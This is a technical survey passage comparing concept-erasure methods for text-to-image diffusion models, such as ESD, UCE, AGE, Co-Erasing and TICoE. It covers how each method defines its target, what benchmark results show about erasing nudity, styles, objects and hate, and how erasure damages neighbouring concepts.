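Armpits, bellies and feet account for 711 of the base model's 1,042 detections. UCE appears to remove 38 percent of the nudity on the nine-class count, but produces slightly more than the base model on the six-class count. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion is the worst of the seven erasure results on the nine-class count, but does better than both UCE and RECE on the six-class count. Although the same detector scored every model, the ranking below the top two still depended on which body parts were counted.

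Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked 13 models with both NudeNet and their judge. In both rankings, the unmodified base model came last, ESD came second to last, and their own method came first, though it tied with RECE under NudeNet. The ranks of the models in between differed by up to three places. A shared detector can therefore separate methods whose results are far apart, but a small lead in a nudity table is weak evidence that one method is better unless the lead holds under a second rule or judge.

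For hate, even large differences may be hard to interpret. Q16 flagged 16.6 percent of the harmless images in the hate category of *UnsafeBench*. If it flagged harmless images from an erased model at the same rate, a method that removed every hateful image would still have a detection rate of about 17 percent.

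## What the methods take a concept to be

A detector determines what counts as nudity after an erasure, but the erasure method needs its own definition of the target beforehand. In most methods, that definition is a word or a short phrase.

### Three objectives

ESD trains the model so that the target's name has the opposite of its usual effect. For a target with the name $c$, the training goal is

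$$\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)]$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the base model's frozen weights, $\theta$ for the weights in training, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. The term in brackets is the one that classifier-free guidance exaggerates, here with its sign reversed. At each training step, the model in training draws a partly finished picture from the name, the frozen model predicts the noise in that picture with and without the name, and the update moves the new model's prediction towards the right-hand side. Suppose that $\eta=1$ and that the prediction without a prompt stays the same. Classifier-free guidance will then push a picture away from the old concept exactly as hard as it used to push towards it. Nothing in the formula specifies what should appear instead.

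Gandikota and colleagues derive this from a more ambitious goal, which is to make an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the base model associates it with the name:

$$P_{\theta}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

That goal covers every image that fits the name, whatever the prompt. But the training step corrects the prediction for only one prompt, so it can affect other prompts only through the weights they share.

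Concept ablation gives the model something to draw instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ask the user for an anchor concept that is similar to the target or includes it, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, the base model makes 1,000 pictures from them, and a copy of each prompt has "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". Training then reduces the average of

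$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c_{\text{anchor}},t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c_{\text{target}},t)\rVert$$

over noisy versions of the cat pictures, with the anchor's prediction held fixed, until both prompts lead to the same kind of picture. An extra term keeps "cat" itself intact, which matters because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word. Kumari and colleagues tested four characters, eight memorised images and four painters (Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and Greg Rutkowski).

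UCE also uses an anchor, but it needs no pictures. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for a new matrix $W$ to replace the old $W_K$ or $W_V$ in each cross-attention layer:

$$\min_W\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of targets, $P$ the list of retained concepts, and $c_i^*$ the text vector of the anchor for target $c_i$. The first sum sends each target's vector to the output that its anchor used to produce. The second holds the outputs of the retained concepts where they were. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

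$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^T+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, so the method adds one retention term for each coordinate axis. When a name has several tokens, the edit matches its last token to the anchor's last token, so the method treats a concept as one vector per name.

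This objective is still in use. *Empty SPACE* (2026) solves it repeatedly to obtain a sparse edited matrix. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes such closed-form edits as efficient but inconsistent at isolating a target from unrelated features.

### Does the concept have a name?

All three objectives need a name for the concept. "Van Gogh" is close to ideal because it refers to one painter, but the name doesn't cover everything associated with him. After Kumari and colleagues ablated it, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. They could ablate that title too, but only after someone noticed it had been missed.

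"Church" has near-synonyms, such as "chapel" and "minster". In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran the base model's pictures through an ImageNet classifier. The top label was "church" for 84.4 percent of the pictures generated from the prompt word "church", 80 percent of those from "chapel" and 87.5 percent of those from "minster".

Nudity often appears when no word in the prompt refers to it. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a picture with exposed buttocks, which they trace to the word "rhodesian".

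"Hate" is a common word, but it names an attitude rather than something visible. Someone who captions a picture of a swastika tattoo will probably mention the tattoo but may never write "hate". The model may therefore have learned only a weak link between the word and the pictures a moderator would call hateful.

### Does one vector stand for every instance?

Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the name's vector $u$ and an instance's vector $x$ both have length 1, and let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Removing the direction $u$ from $x$ leaves $x-\gamma u$, whose squared length is

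$$1-\gamma^2$$

If every instance has a cosine of 0.95 to the name, removing the name leaves each instance with about 0.10 of its squared length. If the concept instead has three perpendicular forms, with the name midway between them, each form has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, to the name and keeps $1-\tfrac13$, or about 0.67, of its squared length. With $n$ such forms, each keeps $1-1/n$, so removing the name removes less of each form as the number of forms grows.

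UCE does almost exactly this in its simplest case. Take one target of length 1, list no retained concepts, and give the coordinate-axis terms very little weight. The solution then reduces to

$$Wx\approx W^{\text{old}}(x-\gamma u)+\gamma W^{\text{old}}a$$

where $a$ is the anchor's vector. An instance loses its share of the name and gains the same share of the anchor. At $\gamma=0.95$ it more or less becomes the anchor, while at 0.58 most of it survives. Real text vectors are not perpendicular, and the length that remains is not the probability that the content appears, so the numbers show only the direction of the effect. Fine-tuning can also spread further than a linear edit.

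Van Gogh's paintings, at least the famous late ones, probably resemble the 0.95 case. Churches vary more. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased the church class with UCE, its detection rate was still 8.4 percent, compared with zero for five of the other nine classes. Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on a landmark that always looks the same, the Eiffel Tower. They erased five descriptions of it, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. It appeared in 79 of 100 pictures before erasure and in 38 on average afterwards. They take this as a sign that ESD responds to meaning and not just to particular words. That seems fair, though the tower still appeared about half as often as before.

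Nudity ranges from marble statues to pornography. With UCE, erasing the one word removed 49 percent of it by NudeNet's count.

The evidence for hate is harder to interpret. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase a single prompt of twenty terms, from "hate" and "harassment" to "brutality" and "cruelty". On the I2P prompts for hate, the share of pictures that NudeNet or Q16 flagged fell from 40 to 17 percent. Erasing only "nudity" lowered the share to 25 percent at normal strength and to 13 percent at ten times the strength, which is a larger reduction than erasing all twenty terms produced. Some of the fall to 13 percent presumably came from the damage that the tenfold strength also does to ordinary objects. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased the same twenty terms with UCE, but their charts show only nudity counts.

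### Is there a harmless substitute, and can the rest of the picture stay?

For a painter, the anchor is obvious. Kumari and colleagues use generic painting styles, and UCE uses "art". Style and subject are separate enough that most of the picture can stay when the style is erased. The prompt "olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" still makes sense without the phrase about style, and the ablated model generates ordinary olive trees.

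Erasing a church can turn it into some other building while leaving the village around it in place. For nudity, UCE uses the empty prompt as its anchor, which gives a more generic output. The person can stay in the picture, but something has to cover the body, and the empty prompt does not specify what.

Deciding what a hateful picture should turn into is much harder. Kumari and colleagues want an anchor that is similar to the target or includes it, but no ordinary category contains everything in hateful pictures except the hatred. In an antisemitic caricature, the offence lies in how the artist drew the face, so there is nothing innocent left to preserve. Other hateful pictures combine elements that are harmless separately, and researchers have since written an objective that erases only the combination.

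Erasing even easy targets can damage other concepts. UCE erased 100 artists with little change in image quality on COCO captions (FID 15.09, compared with 14.49 for the base model). When it erased 500 artists from a list of 1,000, the FID rose to 72.40, even though the method explicitly retained the other 500.

### Choosing the anchor by measurement

Bui and colleagues measured which other concepts an erasure damages. They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every class and measured the share for which a classifier's top five labels included the right one. The drop in that share is the strength of the link from the erased concept to that class, and the links together form a graph.

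Erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related ones. Erasing the English springer, for example, degraded images of other dog breeds but not of vehicles. Erasing A could also harm B more than erasing B harmed A. Images of two classes, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse whichever concept was erased, and the base model already had trouble drawing both. Erasing Van Gogh, Taylor Swift, guns or nudity had little effect on the other 23 classes.

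They then erased one class from each group with seven different anchors. A synonym caused the least damage but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts and the empty prompt protected neighbours about equally badly. Kumari and colleagues had recommended a broader category, but mapping "English springer" to "dog" still harmed other breeds. The best anchor was a close relative, such as another spaniel. Kumari and colleagues had found that both "British Shorthair Cat" and "Felidae" worked for Grumpy Cat, but that was a single target.

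Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), turns this finding into a search. Leaving out the noisy picture and the time step, which are the same in every term, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{a}\ \lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert^2$$

The method chooses the anchor $a$ to maximize the sum and trains $\theta$ to minimize it. Synonyms of the target make the first term small, so they are not chosen. The second term is large for concepts that the erasure disturbs, which are the target's neighbours according to the locality finding. The anchor can blend several of the 100 words closest to the target in the text encoder's space.

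Bui and colleagues tested AGE on ESD's ten objects, nudity and ESD's five modern styles. After AGE erased five objects at once, the classifier still recognised the other five in 73.6 percent of pictures. The figure was 78.0 percent for the base model, 55.2 percent for the next best method and 23.4 percent for UCE. AGE erased slightly less than UCE, which removed its targets completely. UCE did much better in its own paper, where accuracy on other objects averaged 79.8 percent, but each edit there removed only one class.

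For nudity, AGE left exposed body parts in 1.53 percent of pictures at a NudeNet threshold of 0.5, compared with 2.36 percent for ESD. Its search selected anchors such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", which are reasonable substitutes, though few people would pick them by hand. On the five styles, AGE preserved other artists better than its closest rival, AP, but erased the targets less thoroughly.

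AGE still starts from the target's name, and its graph depends on a classifier that can recognise every node. Nobody could build such a graph for hate and harassment with current detectors.

### More prompts for one concept

Kumari and colleagues had already needed several prompts for some targets. To stop the model from copying a memorised photograph, they asked ChatGPT to paraphrase the prompt that triggered the copying, and many of the paraphrases triggered it too. They added the three that did so most often to the target and used the ten that did so least often as anchors. The average rate of near-copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent.

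Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, make this the general rule. Their add-on, Diversified Unlearning, trains on the target in many contexts and pairs each prompt with the anchor in the same context. For example, it maps "Barack Obama waving" to "a man waving", so the training doesn't push the model to unlearn waving. A language model proposes the contexts, and the researchers keep only the prompts that reliably produce the target. Fine-tuning methods use 20 of these prompts per concept.

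The same trick ruins UCE, because its objective acts on text vectors alone and erases the context along with the target. For UCE, the add-on instead mixes 0.1 percent of related words, such as "an actor", into the target's own token vectors. Larger shares hardly improved erasure and made images of the retained celebrities much worse.

The table shows results for five methods, first without the add-on and then with it. AP and ACE are two other fine-tuning methods. The celebrity and Mario scores are a vision-language model's ratings of resemblance, from 0 to 100. The nudity figures count NudeNet detections on I2P, where the base model has 743.

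| Method | Ten erased celebrities (lower is better) | Retained celebrities (higher is better) | Mario, erased (lower is better) | Nudity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 → 5.50 | 31.68 → 46.15 | 16.25 → 13.50 | 377 → 212 |
| UCE | 4.48 → 2.83 | 31.42 → 24.40 | 21.78 → 26.58 | 253 → 196 |
| AP | 13.55 → 6.10 | 14.97 → 51.15 | 12.70 → 8.60 | 355 → 172 |
| AGE | 18.84 → 12.59 | 6.98 → 12.59 | 11.03 → 6.00 | 300 → 244 |
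| ACE | 29.45 → 13.53 | 76.72 → 75.05 | 0.28 → 1.05 | 39 → 49 |

ESD and AP gain clearly on every measure. The results for UCE and ACE are mixed. UCE's gain on nudity comes entirely from fewer detections of armpits, bellies and feet; detections of breasts, buttocks and genitals total 100 both with and without the add-on. AGE protected neighbouring objects well, but it is the worst of the five methods at retaining other celebrities.

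Pham and colleagues also tested objects and artists' styles. In all these tests, every training prompt contains the concept's name and only the words around it vary, as in "nudity man" and "nudity portrait". This may be why the gain was modest when they asked for Mario through descriptions that leave out his name, with AP's resemblance score falling only from 38.13 to 33.75. In the illustration, the extra prompts surround the name's vector with nearby points, which helps if the concept's instances are nearby too.

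### Adding pictures

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that adding more words cannot solve the problem. When they gave ESD longer lists of words for nudity, erasure soon stopped improving and the quality of ordinary pictures fell. Their method, Co-Erasing, keeps ESD's formula but replaces the name $c$ with both the name and a picture of the target.

The base model generates the pictures from prompts such as "a photo of church". An image encoder turns each picture into vectors, which a second set of cross-attention layers, used only during training, feeds into the network. A picture of a church may also contain trees, so another attention step uses the word "church" to select the relevant features, mainly the cross and the Gothic windows.

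The main tests covered nudity, Van Gogh, parachutes, churches and tench. On nudity, the UnlearnDiff attack had a 76.05 percent success rate against the text-only version. Adding pictures reduced this to 32.60 percent but worsened FID on ordinary pictures from 17.29 to 22.98. Adding the word-guided selection as well reduced the success rate to 16.96 percent, and FID improved to 18.77.

The pictures supply detail that the name's vector lacks, but they show only what the model generates when given the name. Li, Xu and colleagues found that they worked better than real pornographic images. Attacks succeeded 16.96 percent of the time with the generated pictures and 33.90 percent with the real ones. Using generated pictures makes sense for nudity, since the aim is to remove what the model has learned. For hate, the same procedure would start with "a photo of hate", and the training set would lack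 any hateful imagery that this prompt fails to produce. The selection step has a similar weakness. ESD, too, had removed the crosses and left the buildings.

Pictures also bring a new kind of damage, because things that look alike can disappear together. Li, Xiong and colleagues designed TICoE to prevent this. It combines pictures with a broader text target, for which a language model expands "church" into phrases such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each training step the method blends their text vectors $e_i$ into a new one,

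$$e_c=\sum_i w_ie_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

with random weights $w_i$. The result is a weighted average, so apart from a little optional noise it stays within the region that the phrases span. On the picture side, TICoE processes the target's pictures at three sizes, to separate the features that define the target from those that merely accompany it. The combined text and picture information then goes into an ESD-style objective.

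Li, Xiong and colleagues tested nudity, Van Gogh, guns, tench and churches. After they erased "gun", the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded in 2 percent of cases with TICoE, 10 percent with Co-Erasing and 20 percent with ESD. They also scored how well each model could still draw cameras, which are similar in shape to guns. The base model scored 92.54 percent, TICoE 92.06, ESD 68.25 and Co-Erasing 39.68. Without the blended phrases, the attack succeeded against TICoE in 38 percent of cases, so the phrases contribute a good deal to its resistance. The number of phrases had an irregular effect, though. The attack succeeded in 12 percent of cases with 20 phrases and 22 percent with 50, which suggests that the small differences are partly noise.

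TICoE comes closest to treating a concept as a region instead of a point. If its list included all three perpendicular forms from the illustration, training would cover each of them and the blends in between. But someone has to write the list, and the blends have to be meaningful. An even blend of "gothic church" and "ancient stone church" is presumably another church, but an even blend of a swastika tattoo and a caricature may not correspond to any picture. This is one reason to represent a broad concept by several separate examples, as prototype-guided erasure does. In the papers on AGE, Diversified Unlearning, Co-Erasing and TICoE, the test concept closest to violence is guns, and none of the four papers measures the erasure of hate.

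## Names, descriptions and neighbouring concepts

Even a target as simple as "cat" has unclear boundaries. "Kitten" and "a small pet that purrs and chases mice" both refer to cats without using the word. A tiger belongs to the cat family too, but someone who wanted cats removed from a model would probably still expect it to draw tigers. A full test therefore has to check whether an erasure works on descriptions that avoid the name and on subtypes and variants, and whether it spares neighbouring concepts. Of the nine method papers in the EMMA count, three used implicit prompts, and none specifically tested retained concepts that resemble the target.

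### Descriptions without the name

Wei and colleagues ran five methods on all 206 concepts in EMMA: ESD, UCE, concept ablation, MACE and Forget-Me-Not (FMN). MACE trains a small add-on for each target and merges the add-ons into the model, while FMN trains the model to reduce its attention to the target's name. The explicit prompts used the name itself or joined it to another word, as in "cutecat". For the implicit prompts, ChatGPT wrote synonyms and descriptions, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for a dog. Each prompt produced 30 images.

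To check that the descriptions made sense, Wei and colleagues showed 94 of them to four native English speakers, who had to pick the right concept from five. The speakers chose correctly 91 percent of the time for short descriptions and 93 percent for long ones.

The table gives detection rates in percent, first for the bare name and then for long descriptions. (EMMA itself reports the share of images without the target.)

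| Domain | Base model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Concept ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3 / 76.8 | 10.3 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 26.2 | 1.4 / 29.5 | 83.5 / 78.8 |
| Celebrities | 89.7 / 7.5 | 3.2 / 2.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 2.7 / 2.4 | 29.0 / 10.8 |
| Styles | 67.8 / 10.9 | 1.7 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 6.9 | 13.6 / 8.7 |
| Unsafe content | 52.9 / 39.4 | 19.5 / 29.3 | 37.6 / 33.3 | 18.6 / 34.5 | 40.5 / 34.0 |
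| Logos | 42.7 / 15.8 | 9.9 / 10.8 | 6.4 / 11.5 | 10.2 / 10.5 | 27.3 / 17.6 |

FMN, which ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1, had no effect on objects. The detection rate for the bare name was 94.2 percent, compared with 92.7 percent for the base model.

MACE almost completely stopped the model from drawing an object when prompted with its name, but synonyms still produced the object in 9.5 percent of images and long descriptions in 29.5 percent. Wei and colleagues credit MACE's success with names to its anchor, which is specific and unrelated to the target. MACE maps every object to "sky", while UCE maps "cat" to "animal". The model drew the object from its name more often after UCE than after MACE, but less often from a long description.

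The low figures for celebrities mean much less, because the base model drew the right person from a long description only 7.5 percent of the time, which left little to erase. Styles and logos have the same problem to a lesser degree. Unsafe content does not have this problem, and the four methods removed only 12 to 26 percent of the unsafe content that the base model produced from long descriptions.

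The object figures are also less accurate after erasure. Wei and colleagues labelled some images by hand and compared their labels with those from their object detector. The overlap was 0.97 for the base model, where 1 is perfect, but 0.68 for erased models. Part of that drop may come from the prompts, since the base model's images came only from explicit ones.

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, designed a test called EraseEval that avoids the celebrity problem. They look for descriptions that already make the base model draw the target, and only then try them on the erased model. The score for a description $p$ is

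$$M_2=\lambda\cos\big(I(f(p)),\,I(f_C(p))\big)$$

where $f(p)$ is the base model's picture, $f_C(p)$ is the picture after erasing the concept $C$, and $I$ turns a picture into a vector. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if the target is still visible and 1 otherwise. A high score therefore means that the target has gone and the rest of the picture has stayed much the same. A similar score for prompts that contain the name compares captions of the two pictures.

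They tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. For four painters' styles, every method scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named the painter. When the prompt used a description instead, ten methods scored between 0.18 and 0.42. The eleventh, SDD, scored 0.58 but ruined ordinary pictures. In one example, a model with "Van Gogh style" erased still produced that style when the prompt asked for a starry night. Kumari and colleagues had found much the same with their own method. EMMA's low detection rates for styles may therefore be due more to descriptions that don't work on the base model than to thorough erasure.

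In EraseEval, difficulty also depended on the kind of name. All 11 methods scored above 0.92 when prompted by name on painters, celebrities, and characters and brands such as Pikachu and the Starbucks logo. On six objects, the averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.96, with the worst results for "cat", "dog" and "frog". Proper nouns were easier to erase than common nouns overall, but the methods had little difficulty with "tench", "gas pump" and "golf ball", which are common nouns from the standard ten classes. The difference may be how much a word covers, as "tench" names one kind of fish and "cat" includes dozens of breeds. This is a guess, because the benchmark tested only 18 concepts with five images per prompt.

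### Subtypes and variants

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tests variants systematically. Its benchmark, SEE, uses the same 79 objects as EMMA and sorts them into 11 broader classes such as "vehicle" and "food". A prompt can add a size, a colour and a material to the object, with three options for each. Each attribute is optional, so every object has $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car".

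After a single object was erased, prompts for the object and its variants still produced it in 23 to 34 percent of images, depending on the method, compared with 93 percent for the base model. Variants further from the bare name produced the object more often. For example, some models no longer produced a bird when prompted for a bird, but still produced one when prompted for a red bird.

Erasing a broader class did far less. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92 to 95 percent of images, compared with 96 percent before erasure. In seven of the 11 classes, the figure stayed above 80 percent for all six methods. Not all of these results count as failures, because some of the classes are only loose groupings. "Outdoor", for example, contains benches and stop signs, and hardly anyone who erased "outdoor" would expect to lose benches. But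 someone who erased "vehicle" or "food" would expect to lose the things in those classes.

It also helps to erase every variant of a concept. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the variants of "couch" one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once, which left couches in the pictures. Two of the methods left couch-like objects even when the variants were erased one at a time.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench, which tests both subtypes and neighbours. It includes two methods that train against hostile prompts, AdvUnlearn and Receler. The results for "cat", which *Erasing More Than Intended?* gives separately, show how the two kinds of error relate. The figures are the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the animal or object in the prompt:

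| Model | Cat (erased) | Kitten | British shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Hot-air balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 37 | 74 | 99 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 45 | 69 | 86 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 100 |

AdvUnlearn removed most cats but left most kittens. Receler removed both, along with most lynxes and tigers. None of this would show up in a test that used only hot-air balloons as the retained concept.

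A name can also be ambiguous. The base model drew a recognisable animal for "seal" only 53 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for "fur seal". After erasure with ESD, UCE or MACE, the figure for plain "seal" rose to between 67 and 74 percent. The word's other meanings may explain why the figure was low at first, but they don't explain why it rose after erasure.

### Damage to neighbours

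In EMMA, ChatGPT picked the five concepts most similar to each target, and Wei and colleagues compared them with concepts drawn at random from the same domain. These are the percentages of images that correctly showed the retained concept, first for random and then for similar ones:

| Domain | Base model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Concept ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.4 / 94.5 | 87.8 / 74.6 | 93.4 / 86.0 | 91.6 / 79.4 | 94.4 / 94.2 |
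| Celebrities | 78.7 / 82.2 | 78.1 / 68.6 | 86.6 / 81.4 | 89.9 / 89.5 | 89.6 / 87.2 |
| Styles | 67.5 / 68.7 | 31.3 / 20.0 | 39.7 / 30.2 | 62.4 / 58.1 | 39.5 / 27.7 |
| Unsafe content | 95.1 / 63.1 | 92.2 / 48.0 | 93.0 / 61.9 | 95.3 / 57.0 | 95.6 / 58.6 |
| Logos | 43.5 / 39.2 | 31.1 / 27.1 | 38.3 / 33.3 | 36.9 / 34.7 | 48.1 / 46.0 |

For unsafe content, the random concepts are everyday objects and the similar concepts are harmless look-alikes, which explains the gap in the base model's scores.

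Concept ablation preserved other objects perfectly, but it hardly erased any of the target objects. The methods that did erase their targets damaged similar objects clearly more than random ones. Styles were preserved worst, and after ESD erased one artist, the model could imitate a randomly chosen other artist less than half as often as before. Some celebrity scores were higher after erasure than for the base model, which is hard to explain and suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

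SEE found much heavier damage. Erasing "cup" with any of four methods brought cups down to 10 percent of images or less, as counted by CLIP, but recognisable wine glasses also fell from 91 percent to between 41 and 47 percent. Across all retained prompts, the base model scored 92 percent and the erased models scored 53 to 67 percent. EMMA uses the same 79 objects, but its random objects stayed at 88 percent or above for the three methods tested in both benchmarks. Most SEE prompts add attributes to the object, and the two benchmarks use different detectors. In both, erasure damages closer concepts more, but the amount of damage differs.

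Similar appearance only partly explains why erasing one concept damages another. EraseBench includes pairs that people often mention together, such as cup and saucer or lock and key. Erasing one half of a pair with Receler reduced correct images of the other half from 89 to 58 percent on average, while UCE reduced them only to 86 percent. A key does not look much like a lock, so some of the damage probably occurs because the two words often appear in the same captions.

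Erasing an object can also move its attributes to another object. Saha and colleagues used prompts that pair the object to be erased, described with an attribute, with an object to be kept, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". A model that has lost benches might then draw a wooden bird. The base model gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35 percent of images, and this rose to between 52 and 61 percent after erasure.

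Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, compared seven methods on 33 concepts and found none that was best at everything. Receler removed targets most thoroughly but was worst at drawing the rest of the prompt. The benchmark leaves out everyday objects such as cars, since few people would want to remove them from a model. In a case study, erasing Pikachu also made models worse at drawing bananas. The base model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten images, and the models with Pikachu erased did so in one to six.

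One remedy is to add the neighbours to the list of retained concepts. Amara and colleagues tried this when erasing "cat", adding similar animals one at a time. The neighbours improved, though not to their original quality, and cats reappeared more as the list grew. Better anchors did not reliably help either.

Newer papers address harm to neighbouring concepts unevenly. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method for protecting neighbours. Sun and colleagues erase one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and average the results over the other nine. This hides any harm that erasing cats does to dogs, because the average also includes unrelated classes such as ships and trucks. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) erases Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob and checks the effect on Pikachu, dogs and legislators.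 Dogs are a sensible test for Snoopy, but legislators are too unrelated to the erased characters to reveal much about harm to neighbours.

### Gender and ethnicity

Wei and colleagues also examined whether erasing a concept changes how a model draws people. They took 15 captions such as "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella", and made versions with "a man" and "a woman". CLIP then measured how similar the pictures were:

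$$B=\text{average of }\big[\text{sim}(\text{neutral},\text{man})-\text{sim}(\text{neutral},\text{woman})\big]$$

A positive value means that pictures of "a person" look more like the pictures of men than those of women. Ethnicity was measured the same way with ten captions, using white people in place of men and Black or Asian people in place of women. The base model scored 0.005 for gender, 0.031 for white against Black, and 0.021 for white against Asian.

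ESD raised the gender bias figure in every domain, to 0.014 after erasing objects, 0.012 after erasing either celebrities or logos, 0.011 after styles, and 0.007 after unsafe content. MACE raised it to between 0.008 and 0.010 in four domains but lowered it to 0.004 for objects. With UCE, the figure ranged from 0.002 for celebrities to 0.009 for styles, and with concept ablation it ranged from zero for styles to 0.012 for logos. FMN lowered all three biases, but its base model had much stronger ethnic biases to begin with.

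The text of the EMMA paper describes ESD as also increasing ethnic bias, but ESD's ethnicity figures are no higher than the base model's in any domain. Concept ablation is the method that increased both figures in every domain, to at most 0.039 and 0.028.

These changes are small, and they depend on the measure. When Wei and colleagues compared the structure of the images instead of using CLIP, ESD's gender figures stayed between 0.046 and 0.052, compared with 0.051 for the base model. Wei and colleagues also point to individual cases where the shift is easy to see, such as a model that draws more masculine people after clocks are erased. So erasing an object can affect pictures of people, but the averages are weak evidence of a general trend.

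### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) propose two models of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name no longer leads the model to draw the concept, although it still can. In destruction-based removal, the name still steers the model in the original direction, but the model has become unlikely to draw the concept under any prompt, so it usually draws something similar instead.

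Bayes' rule helps to show the difference. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$\log P(x\mid c)=\log P(x)+\log P(c\mid x)-\log P(c)$$

The last term is the same for every picture. Roughly, avoidance changes $P(c\mid x)$, the probability of the words given the picture, while destruction lowers $P(x)$ for every picture of the concept.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects, nine of them from the standard ten classes, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. When the prompt named the target, every method looked successful, with detection rates of 4.4 percent or less. Most of their attacks recovered the concept far more often from UCE and ESD than from gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the target's images less likely. But gradient ascent did more damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in 52 percent of its images, compared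 with 75 percent for UCE.

As gradient ascent grew stronger, its substitute images tended to converge on one alternative, while ESD's became more varied. That fits the two models, although some methods looked destructive in one test and avoidant in another.

Neither model specifies what an ideal erasure would do. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken the related style of Edvard Munch, and if so, whether erasing Munch should weaken Van Gogh. EMMA and EraseBench assume it should not, because they count any loss of another artist as damage. This makes sense if the aim is to protect one painter's work. If the aim is to prevent pictures that could pass for a Van Gogh, some similar styles may have to be removed too. Current methods don't let users choose whether related styles are affected. Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept can harm a second more than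 erasing the second harms the first, but nobody had chosen which would be harmed more.

Nudity raises the same question. EraseBench lists the Venus de Milo as something a model should still draw after nudity is erased, but the safety judge that Lee and colleagues used gave a nude statue its worst rating. A model that still drew the statue would score better on the first test and worse on the second.

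### Why the usual targets look easy

The ten standard object classes have narrow names, and few of them are closely related. When "golf ball" is the target, the other nine classes include a church and a fish but no tennis ball, so the usual average over those nine is a poor measure of how erasure affects neighbouring concepts. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that these classes no longer separate good methods from bad ones, and recommend harder objects such as cats and dogs.

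Celebrities are easy to erase for a different reason. Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely draws the right face without the name, so a method that only breaks the link between the name and the face prevents most images of that person. Breaking the link to the name is less effective for Van Gogh, because a prompt that mentions a starry night can produce an image like his paintings without naming him.

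## Broad concepts such as violence, hate and illegal activity

A broad concept takes many different visual forms. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of violence, which covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots. In the paper's sample images, two existing methods, Safree and TRCE, mainly removed the blood and did much less to remove gunfights and riots. Harmless concepts such as "vehicle" can also be broad. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", the models still drew cars and buses.

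The definition suits violence better than some other I2P categories. Someone could write a fairly complete list of what violence looks like: blood, weapons, people hitting each other. No one could write such a list for illegal activity, because whether an act is illegal depends on the law, and a commissioned mural can look exactly like an illegal one. Hate is in between. It has well-known symbols, such as the swastika, but a caricature can be hateful without them.

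If this is right, a method that successfully erases Van Gogh's style should lose some of its effectiveness when applied to violence and most of it when applied to illegal activity.

### Nine targets in one setup

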